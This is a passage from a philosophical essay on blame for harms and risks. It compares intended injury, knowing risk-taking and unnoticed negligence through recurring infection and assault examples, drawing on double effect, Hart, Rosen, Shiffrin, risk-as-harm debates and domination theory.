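Nagel's explanation separates Kate from Paul most clearly. If the barman opens a window, she doesn't close it, and if the stranger moves away, she doesn't follow. That test alone doesn't distinguish her from Carl, which seems too generous to her. But Nagel also says that if harm guides us at all, it should guide us towards preventing it. Carl tested himself and wore a mask, while Kate knew much more than he did and did nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Michael Walzer's argument that people who foresee causing harm must accept some extra risk or give up some benefit to reduce it. By that standard, Paul pursues the harm, Carl tries to avoid it, and Kate does neither.

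### Redescribing the punch

This view depends on being able to say what somebody intends, but an intention can be described very narrowly. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett argued that even the terror bomber needs civilians only to *seem* dead until the enemy surrenders. If they all came back to life afterwards, his plan would have worked just as well. Similarly, Paul could say that he needed only the stranger's hand to open and that the pain was a side effect. McMahan points out that a person's death or injury is hardly ever strictly necessary to a plan. If people intend only what is strictly necessary, the doctrine of double effect rules out almost nothing.

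Philippa Foot, a British philosopher, gave an absurd example of this. A fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave while the water rises behind him, and the trapped explorers have a stick of dynamite. If they used it to get out, they could claim that they didn't want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". Foot thought defenders of the doctrine would rightly reject this, because the death is so close to what the explorers intend that it must count as intended too. But she admitted that it is hard to say how close an effect must be to count as intended.

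A generous standard of closeness also causes trouble. McMahan imagines a woman whose only defence against a murderous attacker is a flame-thrower at close range. Followers of Aquinas want to say that she intends to stop him, not to kill him. But stopping him with a flame-thrower is about as close to killing him as making civilians look dead is to killing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no clear solution has emerged.

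Quinn answers by looking at what the person undeniably intends for the victim. The bomber intends his bombs to explode among the civilians, and Paul intends his fist to land on the stranger's face. For Quinn, that is enough for direct agency, however they describe the rest of their plans. The Paul of the opening example also cannot describe his plan without including the pain, because he hits the stranger in order to hurt him. The problem of closeness, though serious in war and medicine, is therefore much less serious for a malicious punch.

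People can also call a harm intended when it wasn't. Joshua Knobe's experiments, which the encyclopedia discusses, found that people are more likely to say that someone caused a result intentionally if they disapprove of it. People who are angry with Kate may therefore say that she infected people in the room on purpose, when they mean that she behaved terribly. A better test, which Duff uses to distinguish attacks from endangerments, is whether her plan would have failed if everyone had stayed healthy. It would not have, however much anyone disapproves of her.

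Experiments also suggest that some of the intuition has little to do with intention. In *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, Ziano, Wang and colleagues (2021) gave 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 Americans recruited online two scenarios from a 2002 study by Royzman and Baron. In one, a zookeeper can save most of his species from a parasite either by poisoning the animals in which it breeds or by poisoning the parasite with a substance that will also wipe out five species. In the other, an official who wants to stop a former alcoholic from getting a liver transplant can either lower the man's priority score by 20 points or raise everyone else's by 20.

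Participants tended to judge the direct option worse in both scenarios. On a scale from -1 (indirect option worse) to +1 (direct option worse), the American average was 0.26 for the zoo and 0.15 for the transplant. The overall effect was weaker than in the original study. The zoo scenario contrasts harm as a means with harm as a side effect, so its result fits the doctrine of double effect. The transplant scenario lacks this contrast because the official is trying to deprive the same man of the same liver either way, yet some people still judged him less harshly for doing it indirectly.

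### Whether indifference is any better than malice

The other main objection is that an unintended injury can show just as much contempt as an intended one. Fischer and colleagues illustrate this with a bomb in a box next to some valuable library books. In one version, you save the books by asking Mary, who doesn't know about the bomb, to fetch the box, and you expect the bomb to kill her. In another, you carry the box to the table where Mary is working, put it down and run.

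Only the Mary who fetches the box is useful to you. Yet Fischer and colleagues think the two acts are equally hard to justify, and that the other Mary, the one at the table, is worse off because her death serves no purpose. They quote the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who wrote that "the offensive attitude can be found on both sides of the line." Kate's stranger is in the same position as the Mary at the table, since he could fairly say that Kate didn't even need him to be ill.

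A defender can rightly reply that Duff's hostility and indifference are different kinds of wrong, but this doesn't show which is worse. One way to compare them is by how much weight each person gives to the stranger's welfare. Carl gives it proper weight. Kate gives it a little, since she would prefer him to stay well, but not enough to stay at home. A completely indifferent person gives it none. Paul gives it negative weight, because he counts the stranger's pain as a reason to punch him. When the injury is the same, as in the opening example, Paul's attitude is the worst of the five.

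An intended injury can be the lesser wrong when the unintended harm is much more serious. A man who punches his rival to give him a black eye may be horrified at the thought of killing him. A woman who knows she has a deadly infection and sits down among transplant patients because she wants a drink is willing to let several people die for almost nothing. She doesn't intend any harm, but it would be strange to say that she wrongs them less than he wrongs his rival.

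Suppose that Paul bears the stranger no ill will and hits him only to make him let go of the phone. He would have been just as pleased if the man had dropped it when Paul shouted, as Kate would be pleased if nobody caught her flu. Paul doesn't value the stranger's pain for its own sake, so malice can't make his wrong worse than Kate's. If it is worse, that must be because he used the man's body or aimed to hurt him. Anyone who doesn't think it is worse has reason to conclude that an ordinary punch is a worse wrong because of its malice, and that intention alone adds little.

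## Blame for risks taken knowingly and risks never noticed

Kate and Sam knew that they might make somebody ill, and they went out anyway. Nell had a sore throat and a sick cousin, but it never occurred to her that she might infect anyone. Philosophers disagree about whether she deserves any blame. Some think that people are to blame only for risks they knew they were taking, which can be called the *awareness view*. Others think that failing to notice a risk can itself be a fault. If the awareness view is right, many people who pass on infections have done nothing blameworthy, even if they could easily have avoided infecting others.

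### One fault in place of three

Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan, two American legal theorists, defended the awareness view in *Crime and Culpability* (2009). They want to fold purpose and knowledge into recklessness to make a single fault, which they describe as "insufficient concern" for the legally protected interests of others. People show it when they choose to take a risk with somebody else's interests for reasons that aren't good enough to justify the risk as they see it at the time.

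Suppose Sam thinks he has a one in ten chance of giving someone a week of illness, and Kate thinks she almost certainly will. Kate is more to blame because she accepts nearly ten times as much risk for the same reason, an evening out. Paul is about as sure of hurting a stranger as Kate is, but he is the worst of the three because he wants the man to suffer, which does nothing to justify the punch. His intent matters only because it is a bad reason for hitting him. Nell isn't to blame at all, because she didn't know of any risk.

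On this approach, people who intend harm aren't always the most culpable. A boy who throws a pebble at a stranger across a wide river, hoping to hit him but expecting to miss, may be less culpable than a woman who drives through a crowded market at 60 miles an hour because she is late for lunch. In a later article, Antill (2025) also rejects the usual ranking, but for a different reason, arguing that people who kill on purpose but reluctantly show "avoidance-commitments" that callous people lack. Antill would therefore allow more criminal liability for callous but unintended killings, such as the police officer Derek Chauvin's killing of George Floyd, relative to reluctant killings on purpose.

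Weighing a risk against the reason for taking it is difficult. Kenneth Simons, in *Negligence* (1999), compares two speeding drivers. Amy is taking her child to hospital in an emergency. Beatrice is hurrying to a meeting because missing it would delay a new health system, and several people might die as a result. Amy seems justified and Beatrice doesn't, although more lives may depend on Beatrice. Katz (2003), in *Harm and Justification in Negligence*, adds that criminal law gives people little credit for a reason that is nearly good enough. Suppose a man speeds through a busy market to get an injured passenger to hospital, and kills several pedestrians. If the injury wasn't quite serious enough to justify his speed, the law treats him much like someone who was speeding for no reason. Yet if his fault depended only on how far the risk outweighed his reason for taking it, he would hardly be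 at fault.

Alexander and Ferzan's main argument for excusing people like Nell is that "culpability entails control" and negligent people lack it. In their example, two social-climbing parents, busy with guests at their dinner party, forget that they have left their small child in a running bath, and the child drowns. Alexander and Ferzan accept that the parents fell below any reasonable standard of care. But the parents never chose their guests over their child's safety, because they had forgotten about the bath. If people are culpable only for their choices, the parents are not culpable.

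Ferzan and Alexander (2011), in *Against Negligence Liability*, also argue that the test of what a reasonable person would have done is arbitrary. If the reasonable person is exactly like Nell, including her tiredness and other concerns, he won't think of the cousin either. If he knows every relevant fact, he will stay at home, but he would also have stayed at home in Carl's place, because he would have known that Carl's test was wrong. To blame Nell and excuse Carl, we have to give the reasonable person some of their limitations and not others, and we need a principle for choosing which.

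The awareness view excuses some conduct that looks plainly dangerous. Simons, in *Retributivism Refined*, describes a driver who speeds round a blind curve, confident he can stop in time. Alexander and Ferzan would not punish him, because they think a person is culpable only once he has "unleashed" a risk, and this driver believes he still has it under control. For the same reason, they would acquit a man who points a gun at someone's back and is about to fire when he hears a siren and runs away. Infection differs from driving because once Sam has coughed in a packed bar, he knows he can no longer control the virus.

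In *Crime, Culpability and Moral Luck*, Alec Walen argues that a careless man sees less of a risk than a cautious one because he earlier chose to pay less attention than he should have. What he then fails to see is largely a matter of luck. Some careless people may have made such a choice, but the parents at the dinner party don't seem to have.

### Looking for an earlier choice

The philosophers Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman also look for an earlier choice, but they do so to defend the awareness view. Suppose Nell wrongs her stranger without realising that she is doing anything wrong. They argue that she is to blame only if she is to blame for not realising it, which requires some earlier fault that left her ignorant. Perhaps she didn't bother to read a message from her cousin. Either she knew that she ought to read it, or we need to find a still earlier fault. So she is to blame for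 wronging the stranger only if her ignorance resulted from something she did while believing it was wrong.

Rosen therefore concluded that "the only possible locus of original responsibility is an akratic act", meaning an act against one's own better judgment. This condition is stricter than Alexander and Ferzan's, which requires Sam to have known that he was taking a risk, as he did. Rosen and Zimmerman also require him to have known that taking it was wrong. If Sam honestly believes that nobody has to stay at home with a sore throat, they can blame him only if an earlier fault lies behind that belief.

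Mukherji's *The moral status of institutional negligence* retells an example that Zimmerman uses to show that being free to act isn't enough for responsibility. A shopper walks past a department store. If he had gone in, he would have been its millionth customer and won a prize. Nothing prevented him from going in, so in one sense he had control over whether he won. But he had no idea there was a prize, so it would be absurd to hold him responsible for missing it. The analogy works well for a carrier with no symptoms and no known contacts, but less well for Nell, because she had two clues and the shopper had none.

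**Tracing** means following blame back to an earlier act. The legal philosopher Benjamin Zipursky, whom Mukherji quotes, says the earlier act must have been wrong and done with awareness, and the risk of just this kind of harm must have been part of what made it wrong. In a review on Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, John Goldberg gives the example of a driver who takes medicine that his doctor has told him will make him drowsy, then nods off and causes a crash. The driver is to blame for getting behind the wheel, though not for anything he did while asleep.

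Often there is nothing to trace the blame back to. Rosen calls this the hard case in a later chapter, *The problem of pure negligence*, which is mainly about people who act carelessly because of unconscious biases. He argues that such conduct does show ill will, since almost any causal connection between the ill will and the act is enough. He thinks that if we are still unsure whether these people are to blame, it must be because blame requires something more.

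The regress argument also implies that a man who goes to the bar with flu, knowing that it is wrong and feeling guilty, is to blame, while a man who does the same without ever having considered that strangers' health might be his concern is innocent, unless he knowingly did something wrong to become like that. This is uncomfortable because most people would say the second man is worse. A defender of the argument can agree that he has the worse character but deny that it is fair to blame him, because he never had the thought that might have stopped him.

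### Failing to notice as a fault

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart began with an everyday conversation about a broken vase. The person who broke it says he just didn't think, and someone answers, "But you should have thought." Hart observed that most people would ordinarily find this answer quite justified. According to Greenberg's *But What does that Say About Me?*, Hart's test was whether the person had the normal physical and mental capacities for doing what the law required, and a fair opportunity to use them. The mental capacities include thinking before acting, remembering what needs doing and telling dangerous situations from harmless ones.

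Sometimes there is evidence that a person lacks these capacities, such as a defective memory, or repeated instruction that has made no difference. Hart said that we should then accept that the person couldn't help it, but that otherwise we can be as confident that he could have thought about what he was doing as we are that a deliberate wrongdoer could have done otherwise. This is a reply to the argument about control, because Alexander and Ferzan think that people exercise control by making conscious choices, whereas Hart thinks it is an ability that people still have when they fail to use it.

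Hart's test raises a problem like the one about the reasonable person. As an adult with a good memory, Nell could have thought of her cousin, but it is less clear that she could have after three nights without sleep. Greenberg notes that anyone who uses the test must decide which facts about the person and the situation to hold fixed, and why.

Joseph Raz largely avoided this problem. He thought that people are responsible for conduct that results from their capacity to respond to reasons, whether the capacity works properly or misfires, as long as the conduct falls within their "domain of secure competence", meaning what they can do without excessive effort. On this view, a driver who forgets to check his brakes and runs into the car in front is responsible because he can normally remember to check, and we don't have to settle whether he could have remembered that morning. He would not be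 responsible if he had dementia and remembering took extraordinary effort. Raz also made an exception for people whose capacities are blocked or suspended, for example by sleep, drugs or amnesia.

Raz thought that people benefit from being responsible for their lapses. A driver who admits that the crash was his fault also affirms that he can control a car. Telling him that he couldn't help it would imply that he lacks this ability. But someone who is responsible in Raz's sense may still have an excuse, and so may not be to blame.

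George Sher, an American philosopher, goes further in *Who Knew?* (2009). In one of his cases, a mother leaves her dog in the car on a hot day while she collects her children from school. She has done this many times, and it has never taken long. This time a dispute at the school keeps her for several hours, and she forgets about the dog, which collapses from the heat. She never decided to put the dog at risk, but Sher thinks she is still to blame. On his account, a person can be responsible for a lapse because it comes from the attitudes and traits that make her who she is. Greenberg thinks blame is inappropriate here, since a conscientious person might have made the same slip.

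Seana Shiffrin (2016), in *The Moral Neglect of Negligence*, rejects the common view that negligence is a petty wrong, far less serious than malice. In a passage that Mukherji quotes, she explains that negligent people often fail to take care because another aim has come to seem more important or pressing. Mukherji adapts one of her examples, in which a professor hurriedly agrees to meet a student, doesn't write down the time and forgets. The professor didn't choose to miss the meeting, but getting to wherever she was going mattered more to her than making sure she would remember.

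Shiffrin thinks people often create this kind of ignorance through habits they could change. Some explain events away to suit themselves, and others keep ignoring the lessons of past mistakes. She compares the negligent person to someone who "wore earplugs during part of the relevant briefing". In her view, culpable negligence is a serious wrong of its own kind, not a weaker form of malice.

Mukherji largely agrees with Shiffrin's account but thinks she overestimates how much control people have over their characters. The professor may have just had terrible news, or she may have a mental condition that no amount of effort would overcome. Mukherji concludes that individuals often deserve very little blame for negligence, and that powerful institutions deserve much more because they have more information and more control over their own habits.

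Research on hospital infections supports the point about institutions. *Not in their hands only* (Jukola and Gadebusch Bondio, 2022) cites a review of 96 studies in which hospital staff followed hand-hygiene guidelines only 40 per cent of the time. But infection rates also depend on whether there are enough staff and cleaners have time to clean properly. When hospitals outsource their cleaning, the cleaners may not learn that a patient has a dangerous infection. A cleaner who unknowingly carries it out of the room had the capacity to take care, but not the fair opportunity that Hart's test requires.

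Greenberg develops a more basic objection to Hart and Raz from the work of the legal theorist Andrew Simester. He argues that if someone was able to take care, we can ask whether she is to blame for failing to, but her ability alone doesn't make her blameworthy. Greenberg discusses *State v Williams*, in which an American court convicted two Native American parents of manslaughter after their infant son died from an infected tooth. They thought it was only a toothache, and they were afraid that the authorities would take him away if they went to a doctor. They had recognised illness and sought treatment for him before, so they could probably have recognised the danger this time. Greenberg thinks that their wishful thinking was understandable and that they didn't deserve to be punished. He proposes that people are culpable for not noticing something only if they had the capacity to notice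 it and their failure shows ill will or too little good will.

The philosopher Marcia Baron disagrees with Simester. She argues that people who do wrong are culpable unless they have an excuse, so we don't need further evidence about their attitudes. She thinks failing to take a basic precaution that one could have taken is enough to be at fault. On her view, only the Williamses' fear for their son could excuse them.

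### Two drivers and a carrier

A driver who knows he has drunk too much is the easiest case, because almost everyone in the dispute blames him. He is aware of the danger, and wanting to avoid the cost of a taxi doesn't justify it. But he may know only that he is over the legal limit and still feel sure that he drives well after a few beers. Alexander and Ferzan would then have to treat him much like the driver on the blind curve, and he would escape blame for the overconfidence that alcohol tends to produce. Hart would ask whether he could have realised that he wasn't fit to drive.

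Another driver may be too drunk to judge whether he is fit to drive. *On the Anatomy of Health-related Actions* (Bærøe, Albertsen and Cappelen, 2023) describes a man who gets drunk at a party, loses control of his car on the way home and kills a pedestrian. He has no direct control over how well he drives, but he has indirect control because he controlled his decision to drink. Both sides can trace his blame back to that decision, and Raz needs to do so too if drink has blocked the driver's capacities. The *Model Penal Code* has a simpler rule with a similar result. It treats someone who fails to see a risk because he got himself drunk as if he had been aware of it. If somebody had secretly put vodka in the driver's soda water, there would be no earlier fault to trace, and the Code's rule would not apply.

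On the awareness view, however, this driver's blame depends on what he expected when he started drinking. Suppose driving home drunk carries a one in 1,000 chance of hurting someone. A man who knows he is drunk and drives anyway accepts that risk. If the man at the party thought, at his first drink, that he had a one in ten chance of driving home drunk, he accepted a risk of only one in 10,000. Alexander and Ferzan would have to say he is much less culpable than the man who knows he is drunk, even though he is probably the more dangerous driver. If he had left his car at home and took a friend's keys once he was drunk, he may not have accepted any risk at all.

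An advocate of the awareness view can accept this result, since a man who planned to take a taxi does seem better than one who never meant to. Hart and Shiffrin don't have to, because an adult who has been drunk before knows how he behaves and could have asked his host to look after the keys. If he never thought to make a plan, that may itself show how little he cares about other people on the road.

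Alexander and Ferzan excuse Nell, the carrier who never thought about infection. Rosen and Zimmerman would look for an earlier choice that they could blame her for. If she had left her cousin's message unread because she suspected that it would spoil her evening, and knew that she shouldn't, they could blame her for that and trace the infection back to it. But most cases like hers involve no such choice.

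Hart and Raz would look at what Nell normally manages to do. If she keeps away from her sister's newborn baby whenever she has a cold, then recognising that she might infect people is well within her competence. Shiffrin would ask why she failed to do so this time. Perhaps she was looking forward to her evening and did not wonder who else would be there. If so, her fault is a smaller version of the professor's, and the stranger has some reason to resent it. If she lapsed because she was exhausted, Greenberg's second condition would probably excuse her.

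### Someone who thinks masks are useless

Dan sincerely doubts that masks do anything, so during an epidemic he goes shopping without one. He infects the cashier, and a mask would have prevented it. On Alexander and Ferzan's view, he isn't culpable for leaving off the mask, however bad his evidence was, because as far as he could see it added nothing to anyone's risk.

But Dan's sincerity excuses only his decision about the mask. If he has a fever and a cough, he knows that he may infect someone, and if he thinks masks are useless, he should conclude that the only way to avoid infecting others is to keep away from them. A sincere sceptic who is ill therefore has at least as much reason as anyone else to stay at home.

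Dan may also be less than certain that masks are useless. Suppose he thinks there is a one in ten chance that they work, and that if they do, they halve the risk of infecting someone. Suppose he also thinks that without a mask he has a one in ten chance of infecting someone that afternoon. By his own estimate, leaving off the mask adds one in 200 to that chance. Alexander and Ferzan could then ask whether avoiding the discomfort of a mask is a good enough reason to take that risk.

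If Dan is completely certain, the dispute is about how he formed his belief. Simons distinguishes failing to take a reasonable precaution from being negligent in what one believes. Given what Dan believes, going without a mask is sensible, so any fault must lie in the belief. Rosen and Zimmerman would look for a moment when he avoided evidence that he knew he ought to consider. If he read what his friends were reading and thought he was being careful, they would have to excuse him. Hart would ask whether Dan had the ability and a fair chance to find out that he was wrong. A doctor would have had both, but perhaps not a man whose own doctor had told him that masks were useless.

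Shiffrin's remark about earplugs suggests another test, whether Dan is sceptical only when it suits him. If he insists that visitors wear masks near his mother while she is having chemotherapy, he takes the possibility that masks work seriously when someone he loves is in danger, but not when a cashier is. The Williamses also engaged in wishful thinking, but out of fear of losing their son, whereas Dan does so to avoid a minor discomfort. If he doesn't ask his mother's visitors to wear masks either, he is making a terrible mistake, but it isn't a sign that he cares less about strangers.

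### Harm out of sight

Many people who are neither sceptics nor unusually selfish still don't think about whom they might infect. *COVID-19 conscience tracing* (Shaw, 2021) attributes this largely to *moral distance*, defined as people's tendency not to consider how their actions affect others far away in space or time. In Shaw's example, he breaks the rules by having a drink indoors with a friend and unknowingly infects him. The friend, who also has no symptoms, visits his grandmother, and she dies.

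Shaw describes seven kinds of distance. People can't see the virus in others, or notice it in themselves if they have no symptoms. Illness begins five or six days after infection on average, and sometimes two weeks after, so it is easy to assume that someone else was the source. The person who dies may be several infections further along the chain, and because everyone in between shares the responsibility, each person's part seems smaller. Young people may think mainly about their own low risk. People who believe the virus is harmless or doesn't exist won't think they could hurt anyone.

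Shaw notes that philosophers disagree about whether distance weakens the duty to *help* people, but says they generally agree that it doesn't weaken the duty not to harm them. Infecting someone is a harm, so he doesn't think distance makes it less wrong. His first instinct is that he and his friend can hardly be blamed, but then he wonders whether they might have realised the danger if they had understood the science better and used their moral imaginations. He also acknowledges that many people had no choice but to go out to work, and he doesn't call everyone who broke the rules reckless.

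The paper contains no data, so its claim about why people broke the rules is a hypothesis, though a plausible one. Shaw's illustration of how far the harm can spread mistakenly has the number of cases doubling at every step when the R number is 1. R is the average number of people each case infects, so doubling requires an R of 2. With an R of 1, ten steps lead to about ten further cases, not hundreds.

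On the awareness view, moral distance explains why many carriers are innocent. A carrier who never thinks of the friend's grandmother has not chosen to put her at risk. Hart asks whether people could have overcome that distance, which depends partly on what others have told them. In early 2021 the British government was telling people in England to "act like you've got it", and Shaw estimated that about one in 100 people there had the virus without knowing it. Someone who had absorbed that message could no longer say that the idea of being infected had never occurred to him.

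Shaw recommends *backward contact tracing*, which means finding out who infected a patient. The usual method looks for people the patient may have infected, and he cites a study that found that using both would prevent two to three times as many cases as the usual method alone. He also thinks that publicising a few chains of infection, like the one that led to the grandmother's death, would help people see what they might be doing. If he is right, publicity would make people more careful and leave those who ignored it with less of an excuse. On the awareness view, people who were blameless before would be to blame if they went out after seeing the story, because they would be knowingly taking a risk.

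### Disputes about the word

Part of the disagreement about negligence is over what the word means. Katz distinguishes *knowing* negligence, which the Model Penal Code calls recklessness, from the unknowing kind. People who call drunk driving negligent often mean that the driver knew the danger and ignored it, and Alexander and Ferzan agree that such a driver is culpable. Matt King, who argues that negligent people aren't responsible for the harm they cause, complains that Zimmerman defines negligence too narrowly. Zimmerman uses the word only for people who had considered the risk earlier, which leaves out most of the cases King is writing about.

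They also don't have to disagree about whether Nell was negligent. Goldberg is one of the *externalists*, who hold that negligence, as a wrong to another person, is a failure to act with the required care, whatever the negligent person's state of mind. Alexander and Ferzan can accept that Nell, like the parents at the dinner party, was negligent in this sense and still deny that she is culpable.

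What Nell owes the stranger is also a separate question from blame. In an essay discussed in Goldberg's review, the legal philosopher Nicolas Cornell examines an American lawsuit over a driver who hit a large mule. The driver said he had been watching the road but never saw the mule, and his passenger was seriously injured. Cornell argues that "I didn't see the mule" is not an adequate answer to the injured man, even if the driver was paying as much attention as he should have. Similarly, Nell may owe the stranger an apology, or the cost of a doctor's visit, even if the awareness view is right. Greenberg limits his objection to blame and punishment, and accepts that people can owe compensation for negligence that doesn't reflect badly on them.

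The word "culpable" is also ambiguous. Some theorists use it to mean that a person deserves punishment. In *Negligence and Culpability*, a reply to Alexander and Ferzan, Mitchell Berman argues that people can be blameworthy for negligence, and others can reasonably blame them, even if they don't deserve punishment for it. Someone who excuses Nell from punishment can therefore consistently agree with Shiffrin that Nell has a serious moral fault.

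But a disagreement remains when we describe Nell's evening without the word "negligent" and ask whether the stranger may fairly resent her for not thinking of him. Rosen and Zimmerman say he may not, unless she knowingly did something wrong earlier. Sher and Shiffrin say he sometimes may. This disagreement is about blame, and it depends on whether people can be blamed only for their choices or also for how little they care about others.

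How much other people matter to Nell depends on why she didn't think of them. *Varieties of Negligence* (2026), a psychology paper, reports that people's judgments of negligence vary with why someone failed to think of a risk, including whether the person lacked diligence. Michael Moore and Heidi Hurd, in *The Culpability of Negligence* (2011), examine five theories of why people are to blame for inadvertent harm, and find that each works for some cases but none for all. They are sceptics, but their result also fits the view that only some people are to blame for what they fail to notice. If Nell has gone out with every cold for years and never wondered whether she was making anyone ill, it is hard to see why her failure to wonder should excuse her.

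## When exposing other people to a risk wrongs them

The stranger Nell infected can complain that she brought a contagious illness into the bar and he caught it, without knowing how tired she was or how much she cares about other people. Sam suspected he was ill and Nell didn't, but they put the people around them in the same danger. Some philosophers think that **risk imposition**, raising other people's chance of harm, can wrong those people whatever the person doing it knows or intends.

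This assumes that someone who passes on a virus does something *to* the victim. The public messages of 2020 implied otherwise. The British government told people to stay at home and "save lives", and American advertisers and the French health ministry used almost the same words. If staying at home is a kind of rescue, going out is only a failure to help, like failing to rescue a drowning man rather than drowning him.

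### Harming or failing to protect

The philosopher Helen Frowe objected to the slogan. "I do not save your life if I do not infect you," she wrote. Not infecting you is only refraining from harming you. *Can Staying at Home be Saving Lives and Avoiding Killing?* (Woollard, 2020) describes two cases that Frowe used to explain why this difference matters. In one, a woman can save a drowning stranger but will lose an arm if she does. In the other, she is running from an attacker who will cut off her arm if he catches her, and she can escape only by trampling a bystander to death. Most people think that she may let the stranger drown but may not trample the bystander, although her arm is at stake both times. If going out with the virus is like trampling the bystander, people must give up much more to avoid it than they would have to give up to rescue someone.

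Frowe was criticising Alec Walen and Bashshar Haydar, who had started from a rescue case. A boulder is rolling towards a child, and you can divert it only into your Bugatti, in which you have invested your retirement savings. Most people think you must sacrifice the car, but that without the boulder you could have kept it rather than sell it to save many children from poverty. Walen and Haydar explain that we can be required to make a great sacrifice in an emergency, but that if such demands never stopped, we would have no plans of our own. So they think the sacrifices we owe one another in a pandemic depend on whether it is a one-off emergency or a new normal. Woollard agrees with Frowe that this is the wrong comparison. The boulder would have killed the child even if you had never existed, whereas a contagious person breathing out the virus on a bus is herself the source of the danger.

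Davis argues in *The Ethics of Killing in a Pandemic* that passing a virus to someone who dies of it is killing them. If a man lets a sober friend drive him home from a party, we don't say that he has saved lives, only that he has avoided killing anyone. If somebody infects an enemy in order to kill him, and succeeds, everyone would call that a killing, and an accidental infection causes death in the same way. The virus and the person who passed it on can both kill the victim, just as a bullet and the person who fired it can. Davis leaves open whether people also kill those further along a chain of infections, which would make the first person with the virus responsible for millions of deaths.

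Frowe and Davis both class fatal careless infection, like fatal drunk driving, as killing rather than letting die. This matters less to readers who share Carlsmith's doubts about whether killing is worse, and Davis himself says that not every killing is wrong.

Woollard thinks the slogan was partly right. On her theory, you do something when you make a positive fact about your location true. "I am at 221b Baker Street" is a positive fact because it specifies where you are, whereas "I am not in Scotland" only rules out one place. Someone who obeys a strict order to stay at home is therefore doing something to prevent deaths, and can fairly say that she is saving lives. But if she goes out and infects somebody, she does harm. Because staying at home is both a rescue and a way of not harming people, Woollard doubts that the usual limits on either apply exactly. She suggests that a government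 may force people to stay in, which it couldn't do for the sake of an ordinary rescue. In return, it may have an especially strong duty to protect them from undue burdens, for example by supporting their incomes.

This applies only to very restrictive rules. Kate could have spent her evening almost anywhere except a crowded room, so staying out of the bar is more like not being in Scotland. By Woollard's test, staying out would simply have been refraining from harm.

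### When nothing happens

Davis deals only with risks that end in death, but most people who go out with a cough don't kill anyone. If exposure itself wrongs people, Sam wrongs the woman at the next table even if she never catches anything.

Philosophers usually discuss this with a more alarming example. Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, describes a woman who plays Russian roulette on her sleeping housemate. She pulls the trigger once, the gun doesn't fire, and she never plays again. If the housemate never finds out, she seems no worse off, like the neighbour the rifle shot missed, but nearly everyone thinks the woman did something seriously wrong.

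The legal theorist Claire Finkelstein argued in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that the risk is itself a harm. According to Thomas Rowe, who criticises her argument in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, she holds that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, and that thwarting their preference not to face them makes them worse off. If she is right, Mill's principle easily explains why the police may stop the roulette player, since the risk is already a harm.

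Bowen replies that people want to avoid a risk only because they want to avoid what might follow. He borrows the example of Dan, who hopes for snow in the mountains so that he can ski. It snows, but Dan doesn't go, so the snow does him no good. Similarly, the sleeper wanted to be safe only so that nobody would shoot her. Since nobody did, Bowen concludes that the risk did not harm her.

John Oberdiek defends a right against being put at risk on the grounds that people need an adequate range of safe options to run their own lives. Somebody who sets a trap on a path takes away the option of walking there, even if nobody ever steps in the trap, and Oberdiek thinks a risk narrows a person's life in the same way. This seems to fit infection quite well, because a man with a weak immune system has fewer safe places to go when contagious people are in the shops, whether or not he knows they are there.

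Oberdiek's explanation fits roulette less well. Bowen points out that the sleeper wasn't choosing anything at the time, so it is unclear which option she lost. The explanation also can't cover babies, who have no choices of this kind to lose, although playing roulette on a baby is obviously wrong. Rowe has a different objection, which depends on what a risk is. Suppose a woman aims a revolver at a man on a park bench, believing that it has one bullet in its six chambers. In fact she has loaded a blank by mistake. The one in six chance exists only in her mind, and Rowe argues that someone else's belief can't take anything from the man.

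In Rowe's next case, the chance is real. A machine tumbles 20 lottery balls and will fire a gun at the man if number 13 comes out, but someone who can predict the draw perfectly knows that it won't. A guardian looking after the man's interests who knew of this prediction wouldn't pay a penny to have the machine removed. Rowe concludes that this risk didn't affect the man's interests either.

Bowen also raises a problem for any view that counts risk as a harm. Suppose one person faces a one in two chance of an electric shock, another faces a one in four chance, and both get the shock. It seems obvious that they have suffered equally. But if the shock is a harm of 100, and the harm of a risk is its **expected harm** (the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability), the total is 150 for the first victim and 125 for the second. Finkelstein answers that the injury, if it happens,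 absorbs the harm of the risk, so both totals are 100. But then the same shock makes the first victim worse off by 50 and the second by 75. Changing the numbers won't solve this as long as a bigger risk counts as a bigger harm.

These arguments make a strong case that the lucky person has lost nothing. Negligence law follows the same principle by requiring claimants to prove actual harm, though *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry, 2022) challenges this rule. Bowen and Rowe still think that the roulette player did something wrong, but that the wrong needs an explanation other than harm.

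### At somebody else's mercy

The moral philosopher Rahul Kumar says that a drunk driver who speeds past without hitting you has "taken your life in his hands". Kumar thinks the driver wrongs you because you are entitled to expect other drivers to keep the danger within acceptable limits. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) build on that phrase in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, using two stories from the *New York Times*.

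In 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, attacked self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, whose mother complained that nobody had asked the family whether they wanted to take part in a "beta test". In March 2020, cleaners in San Francisco complained that they had worked in Amazon offices used by people with the coronavirus, and that their employers hadn't told them. A Ms Carrion, in a similar position at Citigroup, asked, "So who guarantees my safety?" Maheshwari and Nyholm think that the boy and Ms Carrion were both wronged, even though the car missed him and she didn't catch the virus.

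They explain the wrong as *domination*, a term political philosophers in the republican tradition use for living at the mercy of someone else's unchecked power. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes, but he isn't free, because the master could change his mind. Someone has this kind of power when they can use it whenever they like and face no serious penalty for doing so. The car companies chose Arizona for its lax rules, and people like the boy's parents had no say in the tests. Ms Carrion's employers decided how much danger she worked in, and she couldn't easily leave.

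The explanation doesn't require anyone to get hurt, and it doesn't require malice, since Maheshwari and Nyholm say that people can dominate others negligently. It also suggests a remedy, which is to give the people who bear a risk some control over it. But it works much better for employers than for people in a bar. Someone who throws a frisbee in a park also puts others at a slight risk without asking them. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that this may involve an element of domination, but say that the benefits of letting people play outweigh it. If so, whether Sam has wronged anybody also depends on how large the risk he imposed was and what it was for.

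### A right that would keep everyone indoors

Doody's *Chance, consent, and COVID-19* examines the simplest proposal, that everyone has a right not to be put at any risk of harm by others. The philosopher David McCarthy defends this view. But almost everything people do carries some risk for somebody, so if each of those risks violated a right, hardly anything would be permissible.

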